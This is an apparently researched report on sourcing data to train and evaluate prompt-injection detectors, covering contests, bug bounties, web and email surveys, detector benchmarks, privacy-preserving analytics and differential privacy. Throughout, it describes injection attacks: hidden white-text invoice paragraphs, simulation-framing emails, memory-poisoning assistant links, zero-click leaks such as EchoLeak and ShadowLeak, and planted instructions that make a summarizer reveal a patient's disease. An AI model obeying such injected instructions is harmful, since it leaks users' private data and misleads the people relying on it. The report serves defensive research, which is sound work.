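Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the contest emails on models that hadn't been part of the contest. 32% succeeded against MetaSecAlign, the injection-resistant model mentioned earlier, compared with less than 5% of attacks in standard tests. The human-written emails were much more varied than the templates those tests use.

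Contest attacks can also start a training loop. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read successful entries, sort their techniques into 12 families and write 500 new attacks. Without any refinement, 90 of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A few thousand attacks from willing contestants can therefore provide patterns for generating many more.

Gray Swan's results suggest that an attack's value depends heavily on which model it defeated. Of the sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 95 public attacks are all ones that beat Qwen, and they beat none of the companies' closed models, so a small firm building a detector from them would start with some of the weakest attacks. The large companies get better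 attacks, but a company with a vulnerable model doesn't receive the ones that beat a rival's more robust model. Security concerns limit how widely these attacks are shared, even though their authors consented.

The attacks are also less varied than the number of participants suggests. One person wrote the largest family of near-identical attacks, 63 in all, which told the model that it was inside a simulation. They worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and affected nine models.

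### What prizes and simulated inboxes miss

Contests with prizes reproduce attackers' persistence quite well. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that eventually beat the detector built from a prompted language model made an average of about 506 submissions per level before their first success, compared with 89 for the text classifier. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the website showed teams which stage had stopped each email. A criminal who sent 506 strange emails to one hospital's billing office would probably attract attention, but could practice on a private account with the same agent and send the hospital only the version that worked. Contest submissions may therefore resemble an attacker's practice attempts more than the emails the target receives.

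Attacks made by laboratories and contests poorly reproduce how criminals choose a target. Someone planning the glove attack has to pick a hospital, learn who supplies it, guess what its agent can open and decide what is worth stealing. Gray Swan's contest and LLMail-Inject both gave entrants the goal, and at most levels LLMail-Inject also gave them the exact message to send. A defender can learn little from either collection about which thefts criminals will find profitable.

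Contest scoring also affects which attacks teams try. LLMail-Inject rewarded teams more for solving a level early, which encouraged them to reuse whatever had just worked. A criminal might be willing to wait weeks for a theft that nobody notices. Gray Swan's contest came closer to that situation by requiring most attacks to stay hidden from the user.

The inboxes also contain little realistic mail. LLMail-Inject's assistant read at most ten emails at a time, and the organizers had invented all the harmless ones. A hospital has years of correspondence with its suppliers, but a detector can't learn to use that kind of history from these inboxes because they don't contain any.

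Made-up emails can also make false alarms look rarer than they are. The language-model detector flagged none of the contest's harmless emails, but it flagged 5% of 1,000 real ones from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose staff emails are public. When the defenses were combined so that an alarm from any of them counted, the rate rose to 10%. The text classifier flagged none of the Enron emails, but it had missed the most attacks.

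In Gray Swan's contest, the scenarios closest to real use were the hardest to attack. The contest based its coding scenarios on transcripts from a real coding tool, and 2.5% of attempts in them succeeded, compared with 4.8% in the scenarios with other tools. The organizers suggest that the real transcripts may look more like what the models saw in safety training. If so, some attacks in the other scenarios succeeded because the setting was artificial, and a defense trained on those attacks may be correcting a weakness that real customers seldom encounter. But the attackers' goals also differed between the two groups of scenarios, so this is only one possible explanation.

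### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outside researchers to report flaws in a product, and Google's catalog of injections already draws on one. Unlike contest entrants, these researchers can attack the product that customers use, with its real connectors and safeguards. If a researcher fills a test mailbox with made-up invoices and attacks only that mailbox, the vendor gets a working injection without receiving anyone's private data.

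The report also comes with a reliable label, because the researcher explains what the injection does and how to reproduce it. The vendor can run the injection many times, generate variations and train on them.

Bounties provide less information about how common an attack is. Programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so ten researchers who know the same trick may produce one report. Researchers also have little reason to continue once the agent has leaked a made-up list, while a criminal would go on to tailor the email to a particular clerk.

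### What the designers have to imagine

OpenAI's attacker found strategies that no person had reported, so the wording of manufactured attacks is not limited to what their designers can think of. The usual objection, that a laboratory finds only what its designers can simulate, applies better to the scenario, because the designers have to choose the agent's tools and what counts as harm.

In Google's tests, training carried over to the unfamiliar calendar tool against random-text attacks but hardly at all against TAP. Google could add the calendar tool to its next training set because it knew the tool was missing. Anticipating one hospital's unusual standing instructions would be much harder.

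Suppose a vendor's simulations cover 90% of the situations in which criminals attack its agents. Training cuts the success rate there to 1%, but attacks in the other 10% still succeed half the time. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

Even perfect training on the familiar situations would only reduce this to 5%. More manufactured attacks of the same kind would therefore be nearly useless, and criminals who noticed the difference would switch to the unfamiliar ones.

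The vendor in this example doesn't know how its customers have set up their agents, and the invented numbers don't show that it also needs real attacks. The hospital could describe its tools and standing instructions without handing over any mail, and the vendor's own attacker could then look for an injection that exploits them.

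## What real traffic adds

Customer traffic contains attacks written by criminals and a much larger amount of ordinary mail. A vendor could use either to train or test a defense. No public experiment seems to have compared an injection detector trained with attacks from customer traffic to the same detector trained without them, so the evidence is indirect. On balance, it suggests that the ordinary mail would help more than the attacks.

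### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Injection detectors do much worse on data that doesn't resemble their training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), the detector scored 100.0% on a randomly held-out tenth of the data, but accuracy fell to 75.5% when three types of attack were excluded from training and made up most of the test set. Near-copies may explain much of the perfect score, because 70.1% of the randomly chosen test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

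*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes a larger test of the same kind, covering jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. The researchers pooled 18 data sets, then repeatedly trained on 17 and tested on the one left out. They measured AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. Ordinary testing, which draws training and test examples from the same data sets, overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points. For individual data sets, the gap in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

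Part of the problem was that the detectors learned to recognize data sets instead of attacks. A classifier could identify a prompt's data set 96.6% of the time. Customer data could cause the same problem if a vendor added real attacks to its training set but kept its invented harmless emails. The detector might then learn to treat messy, realistic mail as dangerous, so the vendor would probably need to add real harmless mail too.

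Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the kind of text agents read. Two of the tests simulate workplaces. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, banking and chat, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. In each, Liu replayed the correct tool calls to collect harmless outputs, then planted attacks and replayed the calls. A third test, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers about code. The table shows the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

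| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, though not the particular attacks in Liu's test. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts outside any tool output. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the nine that were not in its training data.

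Nine attacks is a small sample, but this is probably the closest published test of whether a trainer would gain anything from the white paragraph without the invoice around it, and it showed no gain.

The Horizon-Labs detector scored highest on both agent tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Its developers trained it partly on five public data sets of instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found none of the tests' attacks in them. So training data should look like what an agent reads, but it doesn't have to come from customers. For example, a vendor could copy the format of an invoice tool's output without using any real invoices. The main limitation is that both tests are simulations, and Liu expects real tool outputs to be messier. The tests also used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker targeting a particular detector would get more attacks through.

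Some detection needs no special training. Liu gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, the user's request and one tool output, and asked it whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At the same false-alarm rate, the model caught 55.3% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 78.3% in τ-bench.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that did transfer well. Trained on Enron emails, it caught every injection in four other collections, including Wikipedia and government reports. But the researchers seem to have planted the same kind of injection in every collection, so only the surrounding documents were new. The detector also flagged between 3.6% and 8.5% of the harmless documents, which would make it unusable on a busy mailbox.

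### What real chats taught researchers about jailbreaks

Researchers have more experience mining real conversations for jailbreaks, where the attack is in the chat log, than for prompt injections. In *WildTeaming* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched public collections of chatbot conversations with real users, who had not been asked to attack anything, and sorted the tricks they found into about 5,700 clusters. They then used a language model to combine the tricks into new jailbreaks, and reported up to 4.6 times more diverse and successful attacks than with existing methods.

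The training set built from these results has 262,000 examples. It includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse every unusual request.

*WildTeaming* is good evidence that ordinary users had invented tricks that researchers' methods missed. It is weaker evidence for training on real traffic, because its training set was synthetic, with examples that a model generated from tricks found in real chats. A vendor that could learn the tricks behind its customers' attacks might not need to keep the attacks themselves.

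Later work has applied similar methods to less private material. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote attacks from contest emails. Anthropic generated the training data for its main jailbreak classifiers from written rules and descriptions of known techniques.

WildChat, one of the datasets behind *WildTeaming*, came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. A similar dataset for prompt injections would have to contain emails and files, mostly written by people who hadn't agreed to share them.

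### Injections found on the web and in email

In April 2026 Google described searching for prompt injections in Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The company looked for phrases typical of injections, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place on its page, and had people check what remained. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection. Google didn't give the total number of injections it found, but it reported a few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

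A search that starts from known phrases can't find an attack that doesn't contain them. It would have missed the white paragraph, where the request for a balance list is in ordinary office language.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found somewhat more serious attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, which it published in March 2026, draws on the company's monitoring data and lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing an injection. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and contained 24 injection attempts meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad reviewer. Other pages told agents to send $5,000 to a payment account or to delete a database.

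Many of the other attempts were feeble. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output, such as an instruction on one page to write the word "cabbage" five million times. White text on a white background, the method used in the glove invoice, made up only 4.9% of the hiding methods, while 37.8% of the injections were in plain view. Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the phrasing as social engineering, but that category includes crude claims to be in "god mode" as well as plausible requests.

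Microsoft (2026) clearly drew on customers' traffic. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email. Such a link can carry a ready-made prompt, which the assistant receives when the user clicks. The researchers found 50 different prompts that told the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source, or something similar, so that it would favor that company in later conversations. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

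These links were usually behind buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. Microsoft traced them to free tools marketed as a way to get recommended by chatbots. After that, anyone could use the tools to generate as many examples as they liked without looking at another customer's mail. Microsoft also published search queries that customers can run on their own email to find links to AI assistants with words like "remember" in the prompt.

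Customer traffic helped defenders notice this technique, though the same buttons were also on public websites. Privacy was unusually easy to protect because the whole attack was in the link, so the researchers could study it without the rest of the message. An injection detector that checks only tool outputs would miss these attacks, because the assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it.

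### Do web attacks resemble attacks on a mailbox?

Someone who plants an injection on a web page doesn't know which agent will read it, what that agent can do or whose data it can reach, so it makes sense to write a general command that might work on any agent. The glove attacker knows that the hospital buys gloves, that an agent pays its invoices and that the agent can probably open a list of balances. This attacker has more reason to spend a week on one paragraph, and much more to lose if somebody notices it.

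Web injections may be low quality because competent criminals weren't yet interested in agents in early 2026, or because they sent their best injections by email, where none of these surveys would have found them. Even Microsoft's researchers looked only at links to AI assistants, and their published queries search for words associated with memory. A survey of the hospital's mailbox would need access to tool outputs or to the mail itself.

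The best public examples of targeted attacks on mailboxes come from researchers. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and without the user clicking anything, the assistant would read it in the background, search internal files and leak what it found.

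Researchers at Aim Security, a startup, discovered EchoLeak in January 2025 after about three months of reverse-engineering Copilot, and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published in June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack. The entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that also lists exploitation as "none".

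The "restructuring materials" email that OpenAI later reproduced also came from researchers' own tests. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company used the email to make ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a connected Gmail account. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

Like the bug bounties described earlier, both discoveries gave vendors working attacks without using customer telemetry or anyone's private mail. But published cases probably underrepresent what customer records reveal, because criminals, unlike researchers, don't publish their discoveries, and a vendor that found a similar attack in a customer's logs might fix it quietly.

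Customer records would also help show whether anyone had used a known attack. Radware points out that ShadowLeak sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's network defenses couldn't detect it leaving. If a criminal had used the technique in May 2025, OpenAI's records might have been the only place to find out.

Radware's account suggests that attackers' practice runs could be another source of attack data. Radware's first attempts failed, and its researchers used the agent's visible reasoning to improve them until the attack worked every time in repeated tests. A criminal practicing on a private account would also use invented mail, so there would be no innocent customer to protect. If a vendor's misuse monitoring could recognize these runs, the vendor might collect a targeted injection before the hospital received it. The account's terms would still govern what the vendor could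 do with the injection.

### False alarms in ten million tool outputs

Suppose a vendor's agents read 10 million tool outputs in a day, and 100 of them contain injections. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs would catch 90 of the injections and flag about 10,000 harmless outputs. Of its roughly 10,090 alarms, 90 would be real.

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is therefore an attack, even though the detector correctly passes 99.9% of harmless outputs. At two minutes each, one day's alarms would take a person about 336 hours to check. In the next table, the catch rate stays at 90% and only the false-alarm rate changes.

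| Harmless outputs flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 50% |

Catching the last ten attacks would barely change these shares. Only a much lower false-alarm rate would change them substantially, and the detector has to learn from harmless text to reach that rate.

Customers notice false alarms too. If the hospital's billing agent reads 50 tool outputs each morning and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

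1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

or about one interrupted morning a month. At 1% it would be about 39%. A vendor can reduce the interruptions by giving the agent a warning instead of stopping it, or by sending each flagged output to a slower and better detector before anyone sees an alarm.

Harmless text also affects how many attacks a detector catches. In Liu's AgentDojo test, PIGuard caught roughly three-quarters of the attacks at its normal threshold, but flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of harmless outputs reduced the share of attacks caught to 2.1%, because some harmless outputs, such as a message confirming a password change, scored as high as many of the attacks.

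Tests on ordinary documents don't reveal this problem. Another detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. The difference seems to come largely from formatting. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

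A vendor can learn something about false alarms from simulations. The detectors that raised the most false alarms in AgentDojo also tended to raise the most in τ-bench, even though different people built the two tests, with different tools and formats. So a vendor can probably rule out the worst detectors without using any customer's mail.

A small benchmark can't measure the low false-alarm rates that matter in deployment. Liu had 339 harmless outputs from AgentDojo. If a detector flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise almost 90,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless outputs. To show that the rate is below 0.0009%, a vendor would need a test with no false alarms in about 333,000 harmless outputs. The vendor could generate that many, but they would reflect its own assumptions about what office mail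 looks like. Live traffic would supply them in under an hour at the volume in this example.

Harmless texts about attacks are among the hardest for a detector to classify correctly. *PIDS-Bench* reports that a detector with a near-perfect score on familiar data blocked about a third of harmless security-related texts from outside sources. Google's web search had the same problem with articles on prompt injection. In the hospital, the harmless text most likely to be blocked would be the IT department's monthly warning about suspicious invoices, especially if it quotes one.

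### How Anthropic measured refusals on live traffic

Anthropic has published the best example of testing a classifier on real traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect customers trying to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They defend against misuse rather than prompt injection, but both kinds of defense have to find rare attacks in a huge volume of harmless traffic.

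In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. They used material from outside contractors, not production data, for the pool of harmless examples. An early version of the classifiers was hard to break but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site.

The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and made the synthetic data more varied. They tested a new version, aimed at chemical weapons, on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of the site. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. A version covering the wider set of weapons refused about 1.74%.

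Sharma and colleagues greatly reduced false alarms without training on customers' conversations, but they needed real traffic to measure the false-alarm rate. A test on invented conversations might have missed how bad the 44% version was, and it couldn't have shown that the improved version was usable.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Anthropic ran it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, recording what it would have refused but not refusing anything. A first check that uses little compute sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second that uses more, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

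The paper compares this with the earlier 0.38%, but the new design probably accounts for little of the drop. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with updated settings, it refused 0.073% of production traffic.

Their results also show why public data isn't a full substitute for live traffic. They had set both the rebuilt older system and a newer single classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a set of real conversations from another chatbot. On Anthropic's own customer traffic, the older system would have refused 0.073% of requests, nearly twice the newer one's 0.038%.

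Nobody has to read the traffic to estimate the false-alarm rate. When attacks are very rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of outputs flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. In the example of 10 million outputs, the detector flags 0.1009% of them, and the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%. To correct the errors, though, somebody would have to look at some of the wrongly flagged outputs, or at least know which tool produced them.

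Cunningham and colleagues list training data "more representative of production traffic" among the things that could improve their classifiers. They don't test the idea.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same injection detector with and without data from customers. An experiment that settled the question would keep the two kinds of real data apart by training four detectors:

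| | Invented harmless text | Real harmless text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufactured attacks | Detector A | Detector B |
| Real attacks | Detector C | Detector D |

The four would start from the same model and train on the same number of examples. Some of the vendor's customers would volunteer the real data, and their own staff would confirm which messages were attacks. The manufactured attacks should be the best available, from an automated attacker like OpenAI's. Otherwise the real attacks might produce a better defense only because the manufactured ones were weak.

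The test data would have to come from different customers and a later period than the training data, so that no detector could succeed by recognizing a supplier's template or last month's campaign. The researchers would set each detector to the same false-alarm rate on harmless live traffic, then compare how many new attacks each one missed. They should also have an attacker search for new injections that get past each detector, because a detector trained on real attacks might be good only at catching old ones.

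This would take a lot of traffic. Suppose detector B misses 5% of attacks and detector D misses 3%. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,500 attacks per detector if each were tested on a separate set. Testing both on the same attacks would reduce the number, perhaps by half. If one tool output in 100,000 contains an injection, collecting 1,500 attacks would take about 150 million outputs. A thousand customers would produce that many in a month if each customer's agents read 5,000 outputs a day.

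Finding those attacks would be harder than collecting the outputs. Reading outputs at random would be impractical because a sample of 10,000 would contain an attack only about one time in ten. If the researchers relied on existing detectors instead, the test would leave out the attacks that all detectors miss, which may be where real data helps most. They could partly correct for this by investigating thefts that customers discovered in other ways. They could also send harmless test injections to volunteers' real mailboxes, as companies already do with fake phishing emails, but the attacks themselves would still be artificial.

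Comparing A with B would be much easier because it needs no real attacks. A vendor could train both detectors on the same manufactured injections and give only B harmless tool outputs from customers who had agreed to share them. It could then plant new injections in copies of other volunteers' mail, adjust each detector's threshold to catch 90% of them, and run both silently on live traffic for a month. If B raised far fewer alarms, the vendor would know that harmless data, such as ordinary invoices, is worth asking customers to share.

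## Learning from private traffic without reading it

A hospital that won't let a vendor read its invoices might still let software learn from them. A model could summarize the invoices, a generator could write artificial copies, software could remove the private parts, or the hospital could train a detector on its own computers. Researchers developed these methods mostly to study how people use chatbots or to improve phone features, and few have applied them to prompt injection.

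### Summaries written by a model

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. It works in stages:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. The system drops any group that has too few conversations or accounts.
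4. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

On 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The researchers also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's misuse classifiers. For each group of conversations, they compared how often the classifiers raised a flag with how concerning a model judged the conversations to be. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers were often wrong. The classifiers flagged requests for résumé help and lists of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

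A vendor could do the same with tool outputs. If it learned that its injection detector kept flagging password-reset notices, it could write a thousand artificial notices and train the detector on them without copying any customer's mail.

Clio would help much less with the glove invoice because, as Tamkin and colleagues say, it isn't useful for identifying rare patterns, "such as a single example of extreme misuse." For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check so that authorized staff can trace violations to accounts. When a group of conversations looks suspicious, a few of these staff may read flagged conversations. Anthropic caught a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way. These investigations excluded organizations with zero data retention.

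Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each study covered about 250,000 conversations, none from business customers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations. Questions that force the model to name a problem in every conversation, for example, are known to make problems look more common than they are. If a vendor asked which hidden instruction each email contained, the model would probably name one even for an email that contained only the hospital's cafeteria menu.

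### Attacks on the summarizer

The model that summarizes a conversation can also follow injected instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this in *CLIOPATRA* to extract private facts from a local copy of Clio. They set the minimum group size at 50 and planted 49 conversations that resembled one patient's conversation. The planted conversations contained instructions for the models in the pipeline, including an instruction for the summarizing model to reveal the patient's disease. If the patient's conversation was grouped with them, the group reached the minimum size.

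The researchers invented 100 patients and tested each patient's conversation among 1,000 real conversations. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. When Claude models wrote the summaries, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for 17 of the patients and was right every time. In another test, across four families of models, the final privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that revealed a disease.

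The attack worked less often on larger collections. With 100,000 conversations, it succeeded against 2% of patients when Claude models wrote the summaries, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a huge volume of traffic and get past human reviewers. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the 2026 results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn enough about a study to target it.

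Anthropic is probably right about the practical risk in published studies of chatbot use. A system for studying injections would be more exposed, because attackers wrote part of its input to manipulate models. For example, the white paragraph could include an instruction for any model summarizing the email to call it a routine invoice.

### Differential privacy and the one-hospital attack

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead limits, mathematically, how much one customer's data can change the result. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include a particular customer. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

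P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε, which researchers call the privacy budget, limits how much more likely a result can become when the customer's data is included. At ε = 1, the result can become at most about 2.7 times as likely. The second number, δ, allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit. When both are small, someone who sees the result can't tell with much confidence whether the hospital's data went into it.

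Suppose a vendor wants to give its trainers a list of attack patterns found in customers' mail. For each pattern, software counts the affected customers, adds random noise, and publishes the pattern only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold T. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, so it is usually within a few units of zero and exceeds a positive number t with probability ½e^(−t). If each customer counts toward only one pattern, adding a customer shifts one count by 1. That changes the probability of any noisy count by a factor of at most e, so ε is 1.

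A pattern seen by only one customer is the hardest to protect, because its appearance on the list proves that the customer's data was there. If the vendor wants this to happen at most once in a million times, it needs

½e^(−(T − 1)) = 0.000001,

which gives T = 1 + ln(500,000) ≈ 14.1.

An attack on 50 customers would then almost certainly appear on the list, and one on 20 customers would appear 99.9% of the time. An attack on ten customers would appear only 0.8% of the time, and the glove invoice, sent to one hospital, would appear one time in a million.

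A better algorithm cannot fix this, because differential privacy requires the published list to look nearly the same whether or not the hospital's traffic is included. An attack that only the hospital received therefore has to stay hidden, even if it would be valuable for training.

An attacker could also send the same scheme to 50 hospitals, worded differently each time. If the vendor counts exact texts, it finds 50 patterns with one customer each, and none passes the threshold. Counting a broader pattern, such as "asks for financial records to go to a new address", would pass the threshold but leave the vendor much less detail to train on.

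*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with differential privacy. In experiments on chatbot conversations, it lost detail quickly as the privacy settings tightened. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300, and coverage of the topics found by a version without privacy protection fell from 72% to 8%. Yet a model asked to compare individual summaries preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time. A trainer could therefore read a list of good summaries without realizing how much was missing.

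Google has used Urania on real users' prompts, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The study's aim was to identify broad trends, which aggregation preserves well.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) also warns that private methods miss categories with low counts. It proposes having a model suggest the missing categories from general knowledge, then sorting the records again. For prompt injection, this could recover a known technique that had fallen below the threshold, but would be less likely to recover a previously unknown one.

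### Would a larger privacy budget help?

With a budget of ε, the vendor can add noise of scale 1/ε, and the threshold becomes

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

At ε = 10, with the same one-in-a-million limit, T falls from 14.1 to about 2.3.

| Customers attacked | Chance of publication at ε = 1 | Chance of publication at ε = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.0007% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | Almost 100% |
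| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The larger budget would help a lot with an attack on three hospitals, but not with an attack on one, because δ hasn't changed. To publish a one-customer attack half the time, the vendor would have to raise δ to 50%, which would leave customers with almost no privacy guarantee.

The larger budget also weakens protection for everyone else. At ε = 10, a customer's presence can make some results about 22,000 times more likely. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with even larger budgets, choosing settings that favored the attacker. At ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the diseases the attack named were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% were correct. Even a weak guarantee can confuse an attacker, but the protection weakens as a vendor raises the budget.

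### Counting false alarms

These methods work much better for false alarms, because many customers have the same ones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies the use of Recorder, an app for Pixel phones. If users have agreed to help improve the app, their phones encrypt some transcripts and upload them to protected hardware used for confidential computing. A model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and only noisy counts leave the hardware, with ε = 1 for each user. Lagzdin and Ramage say a model in the same hardware could also grade the app's summaries.

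A vendor could similarly have a strong model examine every tool output its injection detector flagged and count the apparent false alarms for each tool. Suppose a popular invoicing program produced 5,000 apparent false alarms yesterday. If each customer could add up to ten to that count, the noise would need a scale of 10 to keep ε at 1, and it would typically change the total by about ten. The vendor would know which format to imitate in its training data without seeing an invoice. But the counts would be wrong wherever an injection fooled the checking model.

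Google has since added a layer of encryption that lets the server unlock only a combined, anonymized total, so individual data stays secret even if the protected hardware fails (Gascón and Raykova, 2026, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*). Google plans to use it for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content on the phone. This would let engineers measure how well the detectors work and adjust their thresholds without seeing what triggered an alert. The announcement doesn't report how much the detectors improved.

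### Artificial invoices

Counts can guide a trainer, but a detector needs examples. A vendor could generate them from private mail. Kurakin and Ponomareva (2024), in *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Start with a language model trained on public text.
2. Train it further on the private text, using an algorithm that limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step.
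3. Have the model write artificial examples.
4. Train the classifier on those.

The privacy guarantee from step 2 covers everything made from the model's output. Staff can read the artificial examples, remove bad ones and keep the rest for a long time, none of which they could easily do with the original mail.

Google used this procedure for a safety classifier that checks a phone model's responses. It generated an artificial version of sensitive unsafe content from internal data, then trained the classifier on that version. This is good evidence that a company can build a working safety classifier without training it directly on private examples. Kurakin and Ponomareva don't say how this classifier compared with one trained on the original data.

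*Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that, at ε = 4, classifiers trained on synthetic reviews came within 2% to 4% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on real ones. But reviews have many features in common, which the method can learn without relying on any single review.

*Generating synthetic data with differentially private LLM inference* (Bie and Syed, 2025) describes another method, which skips the extra training and shows why a rare attack would disappear. A language model receives many prompts at once, each containing one private example. The model predicts the next word for each prompt, and an algorithm combines the predictions, picks a word with some randomness, and adds it to all the prompts. Then the process repeats. If 199 prompts contained ordinary invoices and one contained the glove invoice, the ordinary invoices would dominate the choice of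 nearly every word, so the result would look like an invoice without the white paragraph.

That may be good enough, because the evidence on real traffic suggests that ordinary mail would help a detector more than real attacks would. A vendor could privately generate realistic invoices, plant manufactured injections in them, and train a detector on them. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that contractors interacting with an AI assistant tend to be more articulate and more careful about what they say than real users, which is a reason to start from users' own text.

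An unusual kind of harmless email could remain if enough hospitals receive it. Requests to send a balance list to an auditor may be a tiny share of any one mailbox, but hundreds of hospitals probably get them. An odd message from one hospital's accountant would drop out along with the glove attack.

Bie and Syed use a second model that sees only the artificial text written so far. When its prediction agrees with the private examples, the algorithm can use that prediction without drawing on the privacy budget. This works especially well for structured data, where much of the text is formatting, so software-generated invoices are also fairly easy to imitate. On a small set of 1,000 news articles, their method reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for private training, but it did worse than private training on large data sets.

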